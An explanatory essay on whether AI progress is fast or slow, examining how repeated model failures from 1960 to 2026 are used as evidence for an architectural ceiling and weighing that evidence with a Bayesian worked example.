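# Is AI progress fast or slow? How repeated model failures are used as evidence

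## What do people disagree about when they call AI progress fast or slow?

Researchers, company executives and critics have argued for decades about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing quickly or slowly, and much of the argument is about the mistakes AI systems make. Critics point to errors that recur across generations of systems and conclude that the underlying approach has a limit, while proponents expect the remaining errors to disappear as earlier ones did.

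The two camps can accept the same result and still disagree about how much it shows about AI's abilities in general. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result "genuinely amazing" but wrote that current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many uses. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, took the proof as a sign that intelligence is no longer what holds models back. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang thinks the remaining gaps are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

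### The systems in question

The current argument is almost entirely about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. For years, developers improved LLMs mainly by scaling them up, which means using more adjustable numbers, text and computing power. A generation is one round of major releases, so OpenAI's GPT-3 belongs to one generation and GPT-4 to the next.

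Since late 2024 developers have also built reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) uses R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to explain how they are trained. DeepSeek gave an existing model a large number of hard problems, then trained it to do more of what it had done when its answer was right and less of what it had done when its answer was wrong. This method, called reinforcement learning, is easiest to use in verifiable domains such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer.

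An agent is an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that keeps taking steps until it finishes a task or gives up. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at almost any intellectual task, though people disagree about the definition.

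### Five things that "progress" can mean

People who argue about the speed of AI progress are often measuring different things:

- scores on benchmarks
- the hardest task that any system has ever solved
- reliability, or how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do
- effect on the economy
- distance to human-level general ability

AI progress is fast when measured by benchmarks. One much-cited measure, from the AI testing organisation METR, is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes at a given success rate. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*,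 object that benchmarks strip out real-world context and that companies increasingly train on the tests themselves or on close copies. They cite medical studies in which models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the researchers changed the questions slightly. A model that can answer without the inputs was probably not solving the problem the test was meant to pose.

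The hardest task ever solved is a different sort of measure because it is a maximum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz records in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, a week before the proof, forecasters expected one around 2035. By this measure, progress has been much faster than expected. But a maximum shows what a system can do at its best, with a gifted mathematician steering it, and not how often the same system gets an ordinary job right.

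Reliability can also improve sharply when ability has barely changed. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes two models from November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as incremental improvements on their predecessors. Yet coding agents that ran on them went from often making mistakes to being dependable enough for daily use. Presumably the reverse also happens, and a model's ability improves greatly but it remains not quite reliable enough for anyone to give it a particular job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who study how AI agents perform outside the laboratory, call the difference between ability and reliability the "capability-reliability gap" in their essay list *At a glance*.

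Estimates of AI's economic effect have been much lower than one would guess from the benchmark charts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited by Quattrociocchi et al., estimated in 2025 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu is among the more cautious economists, and his estimate predates the models of 2026.

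Estimates of how close AGI is vary widely, and much of the disagreement must be about what the term means. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there", while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had already arrived. R&D World, which reported both remarks, noted that Huang's definition required only an agent that could create a short-lived billion-dollar app. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say the term has always meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and they see no sign of it yet.

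Someone can therefore call progress fast on one measure and slow on another without contradiction. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the AI laboratory DeepMind, did so in an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He said the frontier was accelerating very fast, and listed what had changed since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Models stopped making things up constantly and became able to take in a whole Tolstoy novel, and then came reasoning, followed by agents. On deployment, he had "a lot of sympathy" with the doubting economists, because companies will need a long time to rebuild themselves around the technology. He also recalled how many years ago people had promised driverless taxis everywhere.

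### Four positions

The people in this debate fall roughly into four groups, and repeated failures matter much more to some of them than to others.

Marcus is the best-known defender of an architectural limit. Stephan's *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, summarises his view that LLMs have technical limits that no amount of data will overcome. The Riemann proof did not change his mind. He does not think that AI as a whole is stuck, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he argues for hybrids, in which a neural network recognises patterns and conventional rule-based software does the planning. His evidence is a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. A hybrid solved the three-piece version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best model without a symbolic planner.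 It also solved 78% of attempts at a four-piece version not seen in training, where the other models failed completely. This is decent evidence that a planner helps with a planning puzzle, but it does not show whether an LLM could learn the same skill another way.

A second group thinks that LLMs lack some particular ability that somebody will have to invent. In April 2025, Kaj Sotala cited surprising reasoning failures to argue that AGI still needed qualitative breakthroughs. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, expected none of the known ways of improving LLMs to reach AGI. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond domains with easy verification, and that LLMs would end up as very useful tools. He nevertheless guessed that the missing insights were few and perhaps 5 to 15 years off, and that by default everyone would die within a year of their discovery.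 He added that if mathematics were "solved", which he did not expect, his other predictions might no longer hold. The results of 2026 make that caveat at least partly relevant, so his essay is best read as a statement of the position in early 2025.

Some senior figures in the industry hold a similar view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) cites Yann LeCun, who said before he left Meta that scaling LLMs would not lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research". The article also points out that scaling still works and that the case for it failing soon is mostly a hunch.

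Narayanan and Kapoor think the bottleneck lies outside the model. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates AI methods, applications and adoption, and argues that each moves on its own timescale, with large economic effects taking decades. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates this with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took 40 years to work out that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, and to reorganise factories, training and labour law accordingly. He grants that models are improving rapidly, and told Yascha Mounk in the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that "we're not AI skeptics". A persistent failure therefore means less to him than it does to Marcus. He sees it as one of many reasons adoption takes time, not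 as proof of a ceiling. By July 2026 he was explicitly saying that the framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, places that discontinuity in the near future. The forecast dates have since moved a good deal in both directions. At the start of 2026, the forecast was for fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable people) in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April the same group was shortening its forecasts again, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo,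 Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave faster growth in time horizons as one reason.

The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. A METR report influenced them most. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their own model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate measures pace, and their case did not depend on any old error having disappeared.

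Others have moved the same way. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes a burst of short AGI timelines around the start of 2025, scepticism later that year, and a sudden return to short timelines in early 2026, so any count of opinions depends on when it was taken.

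### Direction, speed and scale

Williams gives the most useful account of the positions between the last two groups. He splits what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will speed progress up dramatically. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades to do so. Each claim combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale, and someone can accept the direction but doubt the speed or scale.

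Williams's "responsible AI scepticism" accepts that capabilities are growing rapidly, and rejects the ideas that LLMs are fancy auto-complete and that deep learning is about to hit a wall. It starts from the view that most extraordinary predictions turn out false, and that it is extraordinary to predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years. He concedes that recent evidence has gone against the doubters. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance to an AI gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it happened in July of that year. *AI 2027*, by its own grading, overestimated the speed of progress. Williams concludes that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the believers are wrong about speed and scale.

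In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest before it could sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

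### The argument from repeated failure

Marcus's position disputes more than speed. If LLMs have a ceiling, a level of ability that they cannot pass however much data, computing power or training they get, then the believers are wrong about where this particular technology leads. The argument for such a ceiling has three steps:

1. A failure of a certain type recurs in generation after generation, although each generation had more data, computing power and training than the one before.
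2. So the cause of the failure lies in the approach, and not in the size or training of any one model.
3. So the approach has a ceiling.

In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus moves quickly from repeated failures to the conclusion that LLMs are not the right answer and the industry should look at alternatives. He writes that LLMs still make things up and commit "boneheaded errors", and he cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that found failures of reasoning even in models sold as reasoning models. R&D World quotes him as saying that systems go wrong on material unlike what they trained on, that he wrote about this in 1998, and that it has happened "over and over and over again" since.

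The long record makes the argument more impressive but less precise. There were no LLMs in 1998, so "the approach" has to mean something like neural networks that learn from examples, and the failure type has to be broad enough to cover errors by very different machines. A narrower description would make the recurrence easier to check, but it would also shorten the record. Recurring errors also don't necessarily come from the approach, since they can recur because a test is faulty or because there is little interest in fixing them. Even a flaw that does come from the approach might limit one skill without limiting others.

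Carlini objects to the idea that LLMs have a ceiling when nobody can say where it is. Physics explains why neither taller towers nor a hot-air balloon will ever reach the moon, but no comparable law exists for LLMs. Instead, he writes, people have drawn a series of lines they were sure LLMs could not cross. He drew one himself around 2021, when he thought that training on next-word prediction could not produce coherent text beyond a few paragraphs. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a line now and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it.

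Proponents reverse the ceiling argument, saying that present failures will go away because earlier ones did. Carlini, writing a week before he joined Anthropic, didn't accept that either. He argued that overcoming a few obstacles doesn't show that no larger ones lie ahead. He still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, though he had "no earthly idea" what.

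## What became of earlier failures that were said to show a limit?

Some of the errors that proponents cite as having disappeared are weaker evidence than they seem, because a machine can succeed on a critic's example even if the critic's reason for choosing it was sound. In each of the four best-known cases, from 1960 to 2025, machines eventually did most of what the critic had said they couldn't, but the critics' reasons have mostly held up better than their examples.

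### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on one sentence, "The box was in the pen." In his example, a boy has been looking for his toy box and has just found it. "Pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator has to choose if the other language has a separate word for each. Any reader of English picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make that choice.

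Bar-Hillel was partly answering the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that enough of the surrounding words would settle the meaning of an ambiguous one. He thought this was true only for intelligent readers. Readers of the boy's story have to know already that toy boxes are larger than fountain pens and smaller than playpens, because nothing in the story mentions it. When he told colleagues this, they usually asked why nobody could simply give the machine that knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". What people know is in a sense infinite, since anyone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the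 same ones in the same circumstances.

He also warned against reading too much into partial success. Researchers who commit what he called the "80% fallacy" finish four-fifths of a job and assume that the rest will take a little more of the same effort, when it will take many times as much.

Sixty years later, he still looked right. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neural machine translation, which learns from examples, on ambiguities that take common sense to resolve, and found accuracy of at most 60.1%. Since 2016, the computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected simple-looking sentences that translation programs get wrong, and he retests them from time to time (*Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, 2023). He saw steady improvement, but in March 2023 five of six systems still translated a soup that is hot "because it contains jalapenos" into Spanish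 as hot in temperature. He also tested a sentence about a mechanic who has "stopped working", for which French needs a different verb than for a broken clock. On one variant, only Bing Chat, which Davis presumed ran on GPT-4, got the verb right. Davis says that nobody should treat his list as a benchmark, since he chose the sentences because programs failed on them.

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the playpen meaning takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. LLMs learn much of it from text that nobody wrote for that purpose. So Weaver's idea now looks better than Bar-Hillel allowed, although the words that help come from billions of other documents as well as the one being translated. Bar-Hillel (1962) later reported a growing feeling that the field would not get out of its impasse "without a radical change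 in the whole approach". He was right about that, but in the same passage he made the much larger claim that the quality of automatic translation would never approach that of qualified human translators.

### Chess and common sense

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, as it is now called, as a whole in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Symbolic AI tries to produce intelligence with programs that manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. One of his targets was Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who had predicted that by 1967 a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus said such predictions would fail.

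Dreyfus thought that skilled people rarely work through a list of possibilities. A person recognises a face, or finds the right thing to say, by judging the situation against a background of habits, bodily skills and culture. He argued that nobody could turn this background into rules, and that a program without it would fail to pick out the facts that matter. The chess programs of the time seemed to illustrate his point because they played poorly, and he reported that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading one.

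AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT arranged a match between Dreyfus and a new chess program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. In his 1968 reply, Papert dismissed a third of the RAND paper as gossip and accused Dreyfus of quoting people out of context. Dreyfus protested that he had never said computers could not play chess, only that none yet played it well. His objection was fair, but the match still embarrassed him and showed how quickly a claim about what computers cannot yet do can go out of date.

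In 1997, thirty years after the date Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It relied heavily on searching through enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus had said skilled people don't do. He may well have been right about people, but a much faster version of an old method was enough for a machine to win without playing like a person.

Critics replied that Deep Blue's brute force was not real intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence. The best-known summary is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". If critics always respond this way, no achievement can count against them. Still, some of the reclassification is reasonable. Many people had assumed that anything able to beat a world chess champion would be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue, which could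 do almost nothing else, showed that they were wrong. They had good reason to change their minds about what a chess victory means, but they did so only afterwards, when it was convenient.

Dreyfus was much more accurate about common sense. The fully intelligent machines that researchers had promised for the 1970s never came, and symbolic AI stalled for roughly the reason he gave. "I figure I won and it's over," he said in 2007. Neural networks, which don't need anyone to state the background as rules, later succeeded. This is the best precedent for critics of LLMs, because a failure recurred for decades and the approach did have a limit.

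Dreyfus's critique of AI is an awkward precedent for people who treat failures as evidence of a limit. A reader who accepted everything he wrote about symbolic AI in 1972 would have learned very little about what computers could do fifty years later. Dreyfus also believed that common sense depends on having a body, goals and a culture, but LLMs have acquired a good deal of it from text without having bodies. One could answer that it comes from the people who wrote the text, who do have bodies, but learning it secondhand seems to work better than he would have expected.

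### The prompts that broke GPT-2 and GPT-3

The third case is about LLMs themselves. Marcus (2020), in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of short passages to complete. In the completed passages, two trophies on a table plus one more made five trophies, four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English.

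Marcus saw GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical idea, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience with hardly any built-in knowledge. The network learned from an enormous amount of text with no prior notion of objects, time or cause, and in his view it failed. Predicting that a number comes next is different from working out what has happened to the trophies. He concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

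Marcus explained the enthusiasm for GPT-2 by the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into fluent output. It is named after a 1966 chatbot that imitated a therapist, mostly by matching keywords. *The Economist* had recently published an interview with GPT-2 with thoughtful-sounding answers. Marcus pointed out that for every answer it printed, the magazine left out four that were less coherent or less funny, so much of the coherence came from the editing. The ELIZA effect is the reverse of the AI effect, and someone who guards against only one of them will consistently overrate or underrate new systems.

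When GPT-3 came out, Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, found the same weaknesses. In one prompt, someone added a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw off the top half of the door. They argued that GPT-3 learns how words follow one another and nothing about the world. On this view, the drinker died because the prompt also mentioned being unable to smell the drink, and passages about swallowing a drink one can't smell often end in death. They admitted that GPT-3 called the mixture safe when they posed the question as multiple choice, but a user can't know beforehand which wording will work.

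Their full results were less lopsided than the article suggests. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless". They designed the prompts to be hard and discarded any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 already handled well.

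In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried some of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly they were graded, and he scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts. Its answer to the dining table prompt was now to take the legs off, which is very close to the knowledge of relative sizes that Bar-Hillel thought no machine could have. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI had not just patched the published ones. He described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that an AI fails, a bigger model does them, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones.

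He also defended some of the "wrong" answers. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had both continued a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with "I speak fluent Spanish". Marcus counted this as an error, but Americans rarely boast of speaking fluent English. GPT-3 was continuing a text, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this was a reasoning test. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* supports this reading. It reports that GPT-3 handled the old GPT-2 examples well when the prompt set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers even silly questions correctly.

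Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning nearly their whole set, and found much less improvement. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, which on 80 examples could easily be chance. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander retested only the failures, so he couldn't have noticed any of this. GPT-3's output is also partly random, so a few failures would have turned into successes even if the model had not changed. I think this objection makes the 2022 evidence much weaker than Alexander's scores suggest. But Davis and Marcus also noticed far fewer bizarre answers, an improvement that their strict grading did not capture.

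The 2023 post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's article. Commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data. One of them rephrased a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web pages with the prompts mostly contained GPT-3's bad answers, so it isn't obvious how training on them would have taught GPT-4 the good ones. Neither reply rules out that OpenAI fixed these prompts specifically, but together they make that a less likely explanation for the whole improvement.

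It is less clear whether the reason given for those failures still holds. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus had already said that what mattered was whether the general phenomena would recur, not the specific strings. He offered to bet that, within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis could find plenty of new failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In his view, a system could give more right answers and still have no model of the world. That may be so, but it is a weaker position than in 2020, when wrong answers were supposed to reveal the lack of a world model. Wrong answers are weaker evidence against a world model if right answers are no evidence for one. His complaint about reliability holds up better, because fifteen correct answers are little evidence that the next thousand will be correct.

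Alexander credited the improvement to size, but Marcus identified the newer GPT-3 as InstructGPT, a version with extra training in following instructions, and that training probably produced some of the gain. Alexander readily accepted that fixing every example would not prove Marcus wrong, since someone could build a slightly less stupid ELIZA that was still nothing like a mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same point in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, writing that even if every new GPT avoided the blunders of the last one, this would not show that GPTs were approaching general intelligence.

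### Alexander's bet on image generators

In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor replied that the errors came from the lack of an internal world model, and that fixing them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a general intelligence.

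They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts, with ten attempts at each:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven perched on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
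- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. DALL-E 2 scored zero.

Three months later Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, announced that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had used robots. The data-labelling company Surge AI then showed the pictures to its own raters, and only the cat clearly passed. It also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail, and nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander had found it easy to see what was supposed to be in the pictures because he already knew what to look for. This was another case of the ELIZA effect, in someone who knew the subject well and had money on the outcome.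 Asking people who hadn't seen the prompts was an easy way to catch it. Alexander withdrew the claim.

Forecasters then made a similar mistake. The community estimate on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the answer was no. In January 2024, Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) that two leading generators still fell short. The better one, DALL-E 3, passed two prompts. Alexander had expected DALL-E 3 to solve all of these problems while being "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different".

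Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the day the bet ended, each on the first try, and that the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled in his favour. By then, OpenAI had changed its method. DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 gradually refine a whole picture out of random noise, whereas GPT-4o produces an image piece by piece, much as an LLM produces text. The result therefore supports Alexander's view that ordinary research would solve the problem, but it is weaker support for his view that size alone would be enough.

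Vitor's reason turned out to be weak, since GPT-4o could draw a bell on a llama's tail and nobody had to build a general intelligence first. Marcus, who was not part of the bet, was making a broader claim. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he agreed that Alexander had won but denied that anybody had solved compositionality, arguing that companies can train on any prompt that has been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also found a more complicated prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right, and he compared the model to a person trying to keep a long list in mind after hearing it once.

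Davis (2025) provides more systematic evidence in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He reran 17 odd requests, such as a rabbit with human ears, and allowed three tries at each. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of them in November 2024, and eight months later it failed on four of those, usually by less. It also failed on a new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned. The remaining errors were mostly about how the parts of an object fit together. Marcus and Davis (2024) had already noted in *Don’t ride this bike* that mixed-up properties became rarer as early as 2022, while errors about parts improved less. A newer generator still made such an error when Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked it to remove one particular leg from a spider. It removed a different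 leg, though this was the best result he had seen so far.

### Speech recognition

Sometimes proponents correctly predict an ability but are wrong about when and how it will arrive. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech technology, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away. They kept saying so for decades. In forecasts collected in 2005, Bill Gates variously predicted that speech recognition would become mainstream in 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Meeting the original expectations took nearly thirty more years and, Pieraccini says, "a completely different technology".

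In 1995, a sceptic who said that existing methods would never produce a machine that could hold a conversation would have been right, even though an optimist who expected machines to do it one day would also have been right. The sceptic's statement was the useful one for a company deciding what to build that year.

### What famous cases can show

We can't use these famous cases to estimate what share of failures eventually go away, because they became famous for being striking. When an expert says a machine will never do something and a machine then does it, people retell the story for decades. An error that critics pointed out in 1980 and that systems still make is a much duller story, and nobody remembers an error that engineers fixed in a month, before anyone had called it a limit.

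The examples within these cases were also selected. Davis collected sentences because translation programs got them wrong, and he and Marcus discarded prompts that were too easy for GPT-3. Both choices make the systems look worse than they were. Alexander retested only the failures, which makes the improvement look bigger than it was.

Even a badly selected case can refute a universal claim, though. One program that reads "pen" correctly refutes the claim that "no existing or imaginable program" could. The cases also show that experts can be confident and wrong about what a task requires, as they were with chess, counting trophies and drawing a fox in lipstick. This should make people less willing to accept on intuition that a task needs "real understanding". The cases don't show that such intuitions are usually wrong, since nobody has collected the ones that were right.

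The cases don't support any single timetable. Alexander wrote that a failure gets corrected "within a year or two", which was roughly true of the GPT prompts, but his own bet took three years, speech took about thirty, and the "box in the pen" sentence took around sixty.

These earlier failures also differ in how they were overcome. Progress in chess came largely from faster machines running an old method, and larger models of the same family, with some extra training, handled the GPT-2 prompts. Translation, common sense and speech all needed a different approach. The history of machine translation therefore fits Marcus's argument at least as well as it fits the argument of proponents who cite Bar-Hillel as a reason to expect that LLMs' errors will go away, because the translation errors went away after researchers had abandoned the methods he was criticising.

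## How strongly does a repeated failure support a ceiling?

A failure that persists in a new generation of models is usually only weak evidence for a ceiling, because failures also persist when progress is merely slow. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the failure if there is a ceiling, divided by the probability of seeing it if progress is merely slow. If the ratio is 1, the failure favours neither hypothesis, however striking it looks, while a ratio of 10 would turn even odds into ten to one in favour of a ceiling.

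### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a certain error comes from a ceiling and a 0.7 probability that LLMs are just improving slowly at the skill. The error survives any given generation with probability 0.95 if there is a ceiling, and with probability 0.7 if there is only slow improvement. The likelihood ratio of one survival is 0.95 divided by 0.7, or about 1.36.

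The arithmetic is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.3 equals odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and each model generation the failure survives multiplies the odds by 1.36. After three generations the odds are about 1.07, which is a probability of 0.52. Someone who began by thinking a ceiling unlikely is now roughly undecided.

A single disappearance is much stronger evidence than a single survival. It had a probability of 0.05 with a ceiling and 0.3 without one, so the odds of a ceiling fall by a factor of six and its probability drops from 0.3 to about 0.07. It would take about six survivals to cancel that out. A ceiling makes it very unlikely that the error will go away, whereas slow improvement is compatible with almost any result for a generation or two. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives a real example of a risky prediction. As recently as 2020, some researchers argued that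 no pure LLM would ever correctly complete the words "Three plus five equals". The word "ever" replaces the 0.95 with something very close to 1, so a model that can add small numbers is enough to refute the claim.

The figure of 0.52 also assumes that the three survivals are independent, which is often false. Suppose the error comes from the way every model splits text into pieces, and no developer has bothered to change it. The error could have gone away in the first generation, but once it survived that one, it was almost certain to survive the next two. The three survivals then amount to a single observation, and the probability rises only to about 0.37. Models from the same period also tend to share errors because their developers train them on similar data.

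An error that persists in a new generation of models is stronger evidence of a ceiling if the new generation differs in some way that could have removed it. Marcus gives a reasonable example in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM. He argues that a paper from Apple strengthens his critique because it found that even the newer reasoning models fail on classic problems such as the Tower of Hanoi. The reinforcement learning used to train these models was a real change of method, and many people had hoped it would fix such errors. If the test was fair, these failures are better evidence of a ceiling than another failure by a model that was only larger.

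The calculation also goes wrong when someone picks the error after seeing which ones survived. If a critic lists 20 errors in advance, about 17 should survive three generations if they all come from a ceiling, and about 7 if improvement is only slow, so counting the survivors would distinguish the two hypotheses quite well. But a critic who writes about one survivor and omits the other 19 errors could have found such a survivor under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio of that one example is close to 1.

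### Which numbers people dispute

Critics and proponents can agree on this arithmetic and still reach very different conclusions. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption in the example at a time.

| Assumption | Probability of a ceiling after three survivals | Probability of a ceiling after one disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Prior for a ceiling is 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
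| Prior for a ceiling is 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Error survives slow improvement with probability 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Error survives slow improvement with probability 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

Critics who want a high prior can cite a survey of 475 AI experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, reports that 76% of the respondents in March 2025 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This result deserves serious consideration, but it doesn't justify a prior of 0.76, because a share of experts isn't a probability and an approach can fall short of AGI without causing any particular error. The respondents had also already seen years of LLM failures, so anyone who starts from their opinion and then updates on the same failures counts that evidence twice.

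The largest disagreement is about how often an error would survive if there were no ceiling. Critics such as Marcus think that a mistake no child would make should have vanished after such huge increases in data and computing power. In the example, they would put the figure much lower than 0.7. Proponents can answer that reliability improves slowly and that nobody was trying to fix this particular error, so a few survivals should be expected. If the figure is 0.9, three survivals raise the probability of a ceiling only from 0.3 to 0.34. The critics' lower figure also means that the error's disappearance would count more heavily against their view.

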